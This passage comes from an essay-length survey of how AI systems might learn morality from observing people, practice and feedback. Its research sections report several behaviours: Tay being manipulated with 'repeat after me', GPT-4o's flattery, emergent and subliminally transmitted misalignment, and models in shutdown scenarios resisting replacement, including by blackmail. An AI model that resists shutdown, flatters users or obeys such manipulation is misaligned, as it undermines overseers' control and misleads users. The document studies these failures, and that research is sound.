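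People can also fail to live up to a standard while appearing to follow it. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to another person. One task was clearly more attractive, and the experimenters provided a coin. Ten participants flipped it, and nine gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, at least nine would have got the better task only about 1 percent of the time. An observer who saw only the flips would have recorded ten people choosing fairly.

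What people do is sometimes better evidence than what they say. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants refused to serve them. When he later wrote to these businesses, more than 90 percent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and LaPiere's presence may have helped the couple get served. Still, a system that relied on the letters would have predicted far more discrimination than the couple met.

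So neither source is reliably better. The gap between what people do and what they say is useful evidence, because it may point to temptation, hypocrisy or a rule that people have stopped believing in. But a system needs a moral standard from somewhere else to decide whether the ethicists should change what they eat or what they believe.

### Learning from a society that was wrong

A system that learns from a past society can't learn from the moral changes that came later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe something close to such a system, a language model called Talkie that they trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They warn that it reflects the culture and values of those texts and can offend users. Because Talkie learned from writing, it tests learning from a society's written record rather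 than from direct observation of its conduct.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study what people today believe about the past. They adapted 12 moral questions from long-running opinion surveys. One, from 1936, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The 240 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom talked to either Talkie or the modern model GPT-5.5. They then tried to predict whether their model would call each of four situations good, bad or neither, and why.

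Before and after using either Talkie or GPT-5.5, participants rated how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who used Talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. Among those who used GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. Talkie's moral outlook was apparently worse than participants had expected.

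The experiment measured participants' opinions, however, not the morals of 1930. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. Participants who met Talkie also lowered their rating of people 20 years ago, from 5.62 to 5.24, although Talkie's texts couldn't contain evidence about them. The GPT-5.5 group lowered it too, but by less. For each question, the researchers had sampled many answers from Talkie and chosen one to represent it, prioritizing the most common position. Participants therefore predicted a single verdict even where Talkie's answers varied.

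This variation matters because the writing of a period includes its critics. A model trained on text from before 1931 learns from abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes as well as their opponents. Its usual answer depends partly on how often each view appears, which in turn depends partly on who could write and get published. *Chronologic* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent the past, points out that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them.

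Talkie also reflects material from after its period. Levine and colleagues filtered out later documents, but the model can still give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. To make it conversational, they first trained it on examples from old reference works such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well Talkie followed instructions, and trained it on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback shapes Talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to the period. If Talkie condemned something that most people accepted in 1930, the cause could be a dissenting author from the time, a later document that the filter missed, or the training with Claude.

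A cleaner comparison would use Talkie's "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web pages. Its makers provide it for controlled comparisons, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. But web pages differ from old books and court cases in more than their date, so a difference in moral verdicts might not reflect moral change.

These problems make Talkie a poor measure of how people thought in 1930, but they don't support the claim that observation is enough to teach morality. A perfect record would have taught a system the wrongs of 1930 more accurately. A system trained on today's record can learn our own society's wrongs in the same way, and its developers can't compare it with the moral views of 2120.

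A system could perhaps look at several periods and project the direction of change, but it would need to know which changes were improvements to know which trend to continue. From 1800 to 1930, one country after another abolished slavery and women gained the vote, so the system might extrapolate to wider equality. The same method applied to Germany between 1930 and 1938 would have projected more persecution.

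Asking people would not settle this. Yakura and colleagues describe research by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert in which people consistently thought that morality had declined. Yet in surveys repeated over the years, people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality had stayed about the same. A system that accepted the public's belief in a decline would try to restore a better past that probably never existed.

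### Criticising the people it learned from

An observer can still criticise much of a community's conduct by the community's own standards. In a speech on 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that slaveholders' conduct contradicted what they said. He pointed out that a black man in Virginia could be put to death for 72 crimes, and a white man for only two of them. To Douglass, this showed that the state already regarded the slave as a responsible moral being. Southern laws also forbade teaching slaves to read, which would make no sense if slaves could not learn.

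A system could find contradictions like these by comparing laws, punishments and public statements. It could also check factual claims used as excuses. If owners claimed that enslaved people were content, it could count how many ran away and examine what they risked by doing so. Observing conduct helps here because a system that heard only the owners' testimony might never discover that the owners acted as if it were false.

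But a contradiction doesn't show which side to give up. Douglass appealed to the equality that Americans celebrated every Fourth of July and concluded that slavery had to end. In 1861, Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, removed the same contradiction by rejecting equality. He declared that the founders had been wrong to assume that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. Observation can refute any factual claims he made about black people's abilities, but not his view that only some people's interests matter.

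A system that started with a suitable principle could go further. Kim and colleagues' third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids a plan that the agent must rationally believe conflicts with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. They name enslavement as an extreme violation because it interferes with so many plans. In the slave-owning town, the system would observe that people try to leave, learn trades and keep their families together, and that owners stop them by force. These facts are enough to condemn slavery under the principle, even if every owner approves of it and nobody in the town has ever spoken against it.

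## From watching to practice and correction

A system that had concluded slavery is wrong would still have to act in the slave-owning town. It would have to decide what to tell men looking for a runaway and whom to trust with the truth. A record of other people's conduct would help, but according to many accounts of moral learning, a learner also has to act, make mistakes and be corrected.

### Habituation

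Aristotle is the usual source for this view. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he held that people acquire virtues of character the way they acquire crafts, becoming just by acting justly as they become builders by building. Repetition alone isn't enough, because people acquire vices in the same way. The learner also needs guidance, as Sanderse explains in *Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?* (2018). In this process, which philosophers call habituation, more virtuous teachers praise and blame a child until she enjoys acting well and dislikes acting badly.

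A child learns that certain acts are just or brave before she understands why. Full practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for, comes later. In Sanderse's example of patience, half an hour may be too long to wait for a first date, but not for a once-in-a-lifetime chance to meet the queen. Aristotle thought such judgement requires experience, because people become familiar with particular cases only through experience. He compared people who discuss virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the advice.

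Watching can also make particular cases familiar, and the children in the inflatable doll experiment learned the attack without practising it. In Aristotle's account, practice trains a person's desires, so that someone who has returned many purses no longer minds giving up the money. A machine may not need its desires trained in this way, unless its training has given it something like a desire for money. But it needs to learn how long to wait or how much to say, and it can learn things from its own failed attempts that people's successes don't show.

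Philosophers disagree about how mechanical habituation is. Myles Burnyeat, as Nancy Sherman reads him, thought that a non-rational training of feelings comes before reasoning. Joel Kupperman associated habituation with Pavlovian conditioning. Sherman objected that this doesn't explain how a trained child becomes a thoughtful adult. In her view, practice is a series of attempts at a goal, and after each one the learner considers what went wrong. Sanderse largely agrees, and argues that the process continues beyond childhood, since Aristotle wrote that adults must keep practising what they learned when young.

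Reinforcement learning looks much like the mechanical version, because rewards shift the network's values. If Burnyeat was right, developers could train good habits this way and add reasoning afterwards. If Sherman was right, though, a system trained only on rewards would miss much of the benefit of practice, because it would not consider why an attempt had failed. A language model can at least describe its mistakes, but this helps only if it changes the next attempt.

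### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Guidance requires a teacher, and ordinary IRL leaves no room for one, because it assumes that the demonstrator is simply trying to do the task well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a game for two players instead, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the situation s and choose an action, and both receive the same reward:

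R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ represents what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates them as it observes the human's actions. Because the two share a reward, both do better when the human teaches and the robot learns, even though neither teaching nor learning is an explicit goal.

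In the paper's example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her |
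|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she chooses the best immediate option, she makes two staples. The robot can then infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, which would make staples much more valuable than paperclips, so the robot makes 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone performing the task without trying to teach the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

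They also ran a simulation in which a robot learned to move around a grid. In one example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the more rewarding of two rewarding areas and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited both. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. The researchers concluded that developers should expect experienced users to teach rather than perform.

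However, a program played the human in this experiment, and it knew how the robot would interpret its actions. Parents don't know this about their children, let alone about a neural network. The theory also assumes that the human knows her own values and that they stay the same. A father who is still working out how strict to be doesn't meet these assumptions, although he may be a good teacher.

### Teaching and posing

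The woman on the tram might act differently if she noticed the boy watching her. She might hold up the card with the owner's name so that he could see why she was keeping the wallet. She might even hand in a five-cent coin that she would normally leave on the floor, to show him that the rule doesn't depend on the amount. This is a reasonable lesson, but a system that mistook it for her ordinary behaviour would greatly overestimate how much she cares about small change. The system has to recognise that her actions are partly meant to teach the boy what she thinks is right.

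She might instead be posing to make the boy or the owner of the camera think well of her. Cooperative IRL does not cover this case because it assumes that the human gains nothing from misleading the robot. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on whom the system's actions affect. Suppose a man gives away his lunch whenever an AI assistant is recording him. If the assistant learns only about him and acts for him, his pose will backfire when the assistant gives away a lunch he wanted. But if a company trains one system on recordings of 100,000 people, his pose hardly affects the system, and he still gets the admiration. People therefore have less reason to be honest with a machine that learns morality from the public than with one that learns to serve them personally.

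If everybody poses as generous, the system may still learn to be generous, as Berberich and Diepold hoped when they proposed recording volunteers. But it would also underestimate how hard it is to be generous, and might expect too much of people when nobody is watching.

### Attempts to build practice into machines

Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, designed a machine that would develop virtues mainly through its own actions. He doubts that copying exemplars is sufficient, because people disagree about who is virtuous and because imitation reaches only outward behaviour. In his design, one network works out which virtue a situation calls for, such as courage when somebody is drowning. A courage network then chooses an action. In the simplest version, the agent attempts a rescue if

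w × x + b > 0

where x describes the situation, b is a constant and w is a weight that changes with experience. A weight of −1 represents cowardice and +1 represents recklessness. Another network classifies the outcome, and a reward function scores it. If the score goes up, the weight shifts to make the same action more likely next time. Stenseke calls the reward "eudaimonia", Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, but in the machine it can be any measurable good, such as praise from others.

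He later tested the idea in a simulation where 100 agents crossed bridges to find food and sometimes fell into the water. A rescuer either saved the other agent or drowned too, depending on the current. On the simulation's scale, the average death rate was 3.04 among agents rewarded for selfishness and 2.45 among agents that didn't learn. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only a little better, at 2.22, and those whose reward combined selfish and selfless aims did best, at 1.84.

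Praise and blame helped so little partly because they encouraged reckless rescues. A successful rescue saves an agent who would have drowned, while a failed one results in an additional death, so an attempt saves lives on average only if it is more likely than not to succeed. An agent that is praised for rescuing and blamed for holding back has no reason to avoid attempts with worse odds.

Some agents could also copy the character of a more successful agent with the same kind of reward. This slightly reduced the death rate among agents with the combined reward, from 1.84 to 1.80, but raised it from 3.04 to 4.08 among selfish agents, because the agents they copied had succeeded by being selfish. Copying helped only when the designers had chosen a suitable reward. Agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also start with moral rewards that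 researchers have defined. In such experiments, agents learn through practice how to meet a moral standard set by the designers.

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object to training moral agents on a single score, because a single score hides conflicts between values and invites agents to game it. They also think fixed rules handle ambiguity badly and don't create lasting habits. They consider a system virtuous if its good conduct persists when its incentives or partners change, and they propose testing this by changing both. Their roadmap combines learning from imperfect exemplars, separate scores for different values, and ideas from a wider range of ethical traditions, including Confucianism.

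The roadmap also includes a method that gives a system a "virtue prior", a simple policy that represents good behaviour, and penalises it for departing from that policy. The system maximises

expected reward − λ × L

where L is the average squared difference between the system's action probabilities and the prior's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose the prior tells the truth 90 percent of the time, and a lie earns g points more than the truth. The system does best by telling the truth with probability 0.9 − g/(2λ). If λ is 10, it tells the truth 85 percent of the time when a lie earns 1 extra point, but only 40 percent of the time when a lie earns 10. So the habit resists small temptations and gives way to large ones, unless developers increase λ to match.

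Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that choosing λ and the prior is difficult in complex tasks. They also ask whether reinforcement learning must ultimately reduce all moral guidance to one number. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show that the combination would produce lasting good conduct.

### What feedback adds, and how it misleads

Because feedback concerns the learner's own actions, it can cover situations that arise only from the learner's mistakes. DAgger has the same purpose. Feedback can also label an action as wrong, which behaviour cloning can't do, and it covers actions that hardly anyone demonstrates. For example, a household robot might open a guest's letters while tidying a desk, and learn that this was wrong only when she objects.

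But people sometimes approve of the wrong things. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he was right to read his daughter's diary, and people comparing two answers prefer the reassuring one to the honest one 60 percent of the time. A common training method would then score the reassuring answer 0.405 higher, by the same arithmetic as in the lunch example. A system trained only to maximise this score would reassure him every time, even though people preferred the honest answer in 40 percent of comparisons.

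OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Observation could help correct such errors. A system that had seen people sometimes tell their friends unwelcome truths would have some evidence that the answer people like best isn't always the one a good friend would give.

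Feedback also depends on what other people notice. If the clerk thanks the boy for every purse he hands in but never finds out about the coins he keeps, the boy may learn to be honest only about purses, and more thanks from the clerk would not correct this.

### Microsoft's Tay

Tay is the best-known case of a machine that learned from the public with too little protection. Microsoft unveiled the chatbot on Wednesday, 23 March 2016, and apologised for its offensive tweets that Friday (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Ingram (*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, 2016) described Tay as an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Tay's website promised users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within 24 hours of its launch, Tay was producing racist and sexist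 abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. One method was to tweet "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat whatever followed, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported. Tay could do this without learning anything from the sentences it repeated. But eWeek also reported that Tay later generated offensive conversations of its own. It is unclear how much of the abuse was repeated and how much Tay generated, so Tay is weaker evidence about moral learning than writers often assume.

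The case does show that people may teach a machine badly on purpose. The users knew Tay was supposed to learn from them, and some chose their messages to make it worse. In cooperative IRL, the teacher shares the learner's reward, but these users apparently enjoyed seeing Tay fail. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this specific attack. A filter might have stopped it, but somebody would have had to decide what to filter out, using a moral standard that Tay could not safely get from its users.

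### Who pays for the learner's mistakes

Tay's mistakes were unpleasant mainly for the people it insulted, and they entertained the users who had provoked it. Children also learn partly through mistakes that hurt other people, but adults usually limit the harm. A child who hurts a friend may also lose the friend, while a machine may lose nothing it cares about.

An AI system can make the same mistake in many places at once. A child who gives one friend harmful advice might be corrected on the spot. But if a rare fault that testing missed leads an assistant to give such advice to 100 people a day, and its developers take five days to notice and fix the fault, about 500 people will have received the advice.

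Developers can reduce this harm by letting a system practise in simulation first. The drownings in Stenseke's simulated world hurt no real people, but the agents could learn only about the harms he had included. Developers could also start with tasks whose effects are easy to undo, or have a person approve each action. These precautions work well for tidying a room but are less useful for learning to keep a secret or comfort a grieving person, since a mistake may be impossible to undo and a supervisor may not foresee it.

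Learning through practice may also burden people who get little benefit from it. If a company places a half-trained robot in a care home, the residents put up with its mistakes, and later customers get the better robot. Some residents may be glad to help, but the company should ask them first, and those with dementia may not be able to consent. Learning from existing recordings avoids this problem, though it has consent problems of its own.

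### When people respond to the learner

A system that acts among people also changes the conduct it learns from. In the cooking game, players shared more after the program helped them. This change was good, but a system can spread bad habits in the same way.

Suppose an office blames technical problems in 55 percent of its emails about late work and admits in the rest that somebody forgot. An AI assistant learns the more common excuse and puts it in every draft. If half of the emails go out as drafted and people write the other half as before, the share that blames technical problems rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 77.5 percent. An assistant trained on the new emails would be learning partly from its own output, and would rate the excuse as more acceptable than before although nobody's opinion had changed.

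People may also change their behaviour to influence what the system learns. If warehouse workers know that a scheduling system sets targets based on their speed, they have a reason to work slowly while it is collecting data. The system might infer that they can't work faster or don't want to, when they are afraid of a higher target. Cooperative IRL, in its original form, would not solve this, because it assumes that the human and the machine have the same objective.

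Developers could label the system's own output and exclude it from later training, or compare its users with people who don't use it. Excluding labeled output would remove the assistant's drafts from the office record, but not the emails of staff who had picked up the excuse from reading those drafts. The comparison becomes less reliable as the system spreads, because fewer people remain unaffected by it, and those who do may be unusual in other ways.

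## Whether the lessons hold in new cases, and how to tell

Suppose a robot has learned from recordings in which commuters take wallets they find to the lost property office and the clerk thanks them. One evening, after the office has closed, it finds a wallet with epilepsy medicine inside. If it has learned to look after owners, it will try to phone the owner. If it has learned that wallets go to the office, it will wait until morning. If it has learned to do whatever earns thanks, it may leave the wallet where it is, because nobody is there to thank it. All three lessons fit the recordings, and the robot would have behaved the same way on every earlier day whichever one it had learned.

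Generalisation, the way a system behaves in situations unlike those it learned from, depends on which lesson it has picked up, and many lessons can fit the same observations. Suppose people at a station find umbrellas, some lost and some thrown away, and only three facts could matter: whether the umbrella is lost, whether a camera covers the spot, and whether staff are nearby. That makes eight kinds of situation. A rule specifies whether to hand the umbrella in or leave it in each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Now suppose the system's recordings only show people handing in lost umbrellas in front of cameras and staff, and leaving discarded ones in places with neither. That settles two of the eight answers, so 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit perfectly. More recordings of the same two situations wouldn't rule out any of them.

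The system will still end up following one of these rules, and what it learned earlier partly determines which one. Recent experiments with language models have tested how much this earlier learning matters.

### Explanations and examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on good examples often fails because the examples don't settle which principle the model should learn. They designed the cheese experiment to show this. A preference for cream cheese over Brie could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The explanatory documents each model trained on beforehand determined which wider value it picked up. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese preferences generalised less well, so the examples also helped.

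In the team's more demanding shutdown test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from messages that the company may replace it, and it can take harmful actions to prevent this. Its fine-tuning examples were all simple conversations with a single question and answer, so none resembled this situation. The documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on both the documents and the examples cut the rate of harmful actions to 7 percent or less in each of the two models, and training on only one of them did not come close to this.

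Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models given the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, one model did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. Written reasoning is a kind of explanation, so this result doesn't show that demonstrations alone would eventually be enough.

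The researchers expanded the same five rules into two specifications of equal length, one by adding reasons and the other by adding more detailed rules. Both reduced harmful behaviour. The rate at which Qwen2.5-32B twisted its rules to excuse harm was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with the extra rules and 2 percent with the reasons. So a longer code of conduct produces some of the improvement that supporters of moral judgement expect only from understanding.

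*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment midtraining" for training a model on such documents before fine-tuning. Other attempts have been less successful. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on another team's documents, which were meant to make it behave worse. The model behaved worse in tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on good documents scored about the same as models trained on bad ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used documents to teach compassion for animals, but the documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. These studies used different documents and models, so they don't refute the results of Li and colleagues, who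 had not tested their method against reinforcement learning. But they show that a model can pass a test soon after learning a value and then lose the value in later training that wasn't meant to remove it.

### Bad habits that spread

A model can also apply a lesson much more broadly than its teacher intended. Jan Betley and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and published it in Nature in 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0 percent before the training. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested having him killed. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

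In one of their control experiments, they trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it for educational purposes. Only the code's apparent purpose differed, and that model did not become broadly misaligned. Apparent purpose also matters when a system learns from human conduct. If a recording of the man taking a bag from a bench doesn't show whether he is stealing it or fetching it for his mother, a system could generalise from it in either direction.

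*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible explanation, in which a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training and fine-tuning then makes it more likely to write as some of them. A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent probability that it should write as a malicious character and a 99 percent probability that it should write as a helpful one. If the malicious character slips flaws into code 90 percent of the time and the helpful one does so 5 percent of the time, each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 18. After three examples, its probability is about 98 percent. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters would provide it, so the odds would not change. Real training is less tidy,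 but the calculation fits both the spread of bad behaviour and the control experiment.

Other results suggest that character is only part of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the training examples but not their content, and the effect fell by an average of 52.5 percent. *Position* (2026) reports that training on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences also produced misaligned answers in 5.88 percent of coherent responses (54 of 918), and training on scatological preferences did so in 4.52 percent (47 of 1,039). Some experiments with openly malicious examples have found similar rates. At least some of the bad behaviour may therefore come from disturbing a model's earlier training, whatever the new examples contain.

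This kind of failure is hard to test for. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), points out that a misaligned model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions. He adds that the harmful answers appear more easily when a question has the same format as the training examples. A developer who tested only whether the model refuses openly harmful requests could easily miss the problem.

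### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Examples can transmit a trait even when they seem unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

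Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. This teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Its student gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. That student gave misaligned answers, including some that recommended murder, about 8 percent of the time.

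The numbers do not seem to contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model did not pick up the trait. Students built on a different network from the teacher's did not reliably pick it up either. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began as the same network.

A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change to the network's adjustable values that turned the starting model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each value. If a student starts from the same network and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, reducing the squared difference between them, its values change by about ηJᵀJΔ,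 where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If the student starts from a different network, it has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

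*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added values instead of the whole network. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after a full run. The dispute therefore bears on how often developers will encounter the problem.

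### From model-written examples to human conduct

These experiments tested language models on examples that other models had written or that researchers had selected to make a point, so the results may not carry over to records of human conduct.

Subliminal learning is the least likely to carry over directly, because a person and the network that learns from her don't share a starting point. But developers often use models to describe or label recordings. EgoNormia, for example, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write its scene descriptions. If an earlier, misaligned version of a system captioned the recordings, the next version could pick up its faults even from accurate captions.

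Emergent misalignment could arise from human examples, but attempts to produce it that way have mostly failed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training models on insecure code and incorrect answers written by people. The bad human data produced more misalignment on average than comparable good data, but inconsistently, and many of the models' answers were barely coherent. An internal feature that was strongly active after training on bad model-written data was mostly inactive after training on the bad human data. The researchers concluded that the misalignment from human data was probably not the same effect.

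*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also failed to produce the effect by training on human-written documents, but succeeded with question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from selected documents. Pairs based on randomly chosen documents had a much weaker effect, so the content also mattered. The researchers leave open whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from some property of model-written text.

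This is only mildly reassuring about systems that learn by watching people. The coding experiment used only bad examples, whereas ordinary people mix good and bad conduct. A man who keeps a wallet he found may phone his mother the same evening, which counts against his being malicious in general. A system trained on whole days of his life would have less reason to generalise from the wallet than one trained on a collection of thefts. Developers would remove this protection if they selected recordings for a particular purpose, such as teaching a system to recognise crime.

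*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closer to learning from people's choices. Its researchers fine-tuned language models on a small set of human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker of two patients less often than people did, and they never expressed indecision. Afterwards, their choices moved closer to people's, and a substantial share of their answers were undecided. A small set of decisions can evidently change a model's moral preferences. But the researchers tested the models on the same kind of decision they were trained on, and choosing between patients is closer to giving a verdict than to ordinary conduct.

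### Training on an ethical character

Del Pinal and colleagues asked whether good habits spread as bad ones do. They started with a version of the small model Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse anything. It gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of 240 requests in the safety test HarmBench. They then trained copies of it on one of four constitutions. Three were based on major ethical theories:

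- Consequentialism judges actions by their results.
- Deontology judges actions by duties and prohibitions.
- Virtue ethics starts from good character and practical judgement.

They based the fourth, which they call "subordinate", on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, and instructed the system to let humans set its ultimate goals.

To make each training example, the researchers had the helpful model answer a harmful request. A larger model then criticised and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution. When the request was for ways to ruin a colleague's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but the consequentialist answer mentioned damage to the team and the deontological one mentioned inviolable dignity. Each copy trained on 500 such examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Some copies trained on a broad range of harmful requests, some only on requests about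 harassment, and some only on requests about illegal acts. The figures below are the percentages of HarmBench requests that the copies answered harmfully after training.

| Constitution | Broad range | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

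Models trained only on harassment also gave fewer harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers, a category the researchers had removed from the training examples. The rate of harmful answers fell from 97.6 percent to between 31.9 and 44.3 percent. The virtue ethics constitution produced the safest model after broad training, but the consequentialist constitution produced the safest one after training on harassment alone. A developer who picked a constitution by its results on familiar requests might therefore pick the wrong one for unfamiliar requests.

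The researchers next asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements, most of them typical of a particular ethical theory. The original model agreed with 61 percent of the utilitarian positions and 63 percent of the deontological ones. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model agreed with 84 percent of the utilitarian positions and 32 percent of the deontological ones, while the deontological model agreed with 35 and 96 percent. Training the models to refuse to help with bullying had apparently also taught each one a good deal about the theory behind the refusal.

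However, a model may have learned to talk like a consequentialist, for example, without learning to weigh consequences. The training answers contained each theory's vocabulary, and the models used the same vocabulary when they endorsed the statements. The virtue ethics result is also uninformative because the original model already agreed with 93 percent of those positions. As for safety, refusing one kind of harmful request is good practice for refusing others. The study had no model trained on refusals without ethical reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning added.

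A trait that carries over to new cases may still be the wrong one for a machine. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) compared models trained on a virtue ethics constitution, a subordinate one and a generic "helpful and harmless" one. They used Mistral 7B and repeated the main comparisons with larger models. They measured general safety and whether the models endorsed 779 statements about things like gaining power, escaping oversight and standing one's ground. The virtue ethics models were about as safe as the generic ones on ordinary harmful requests, but endorsed significantly more of the worrying statements. The subordinate models endorsed the fewest, but were easier to misuse. Further training in virtue made a generic model endorse more of the worrying statements, and further training in subordination had the opposite effect.

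They also tested behaviour, because a model may not act on the views it endorses. In 50 conversations, a person with apparent authority pressed the model to give up something, such as computing resources or the freedom to act without approval. In 240 other scenarios, the model read in staff messages that the organisation planned to replace or restrict it. The virtue ethics models resisted more than the subordinate ones in both tests.

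The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The virtue ethics constitution requires autonomy, dignity and a sense of self-worth, so the instructions almost called for some resistance to interference. In the staff message scenarios, both blackmail and asking the organisation to reconsider counted as acting against its decision, though many people would want a conscientious employee to ask. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that they measured dispositions that would be dangerous in an extremely capable system, not whether a virtuous system would have harmful goals.

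Their result still raises a problem for any plan to have machines imitate exemplars. People admire a woman who refuses to let others push her around, partly because her power is limited and other people can stop her if she is wrong. A machine that learned this trait from her perfectly might resist engineers who want to switch it off. Copying the trait accurately would then be a mistake, even though it was sound in her situation.

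### Agreement with human verdicts

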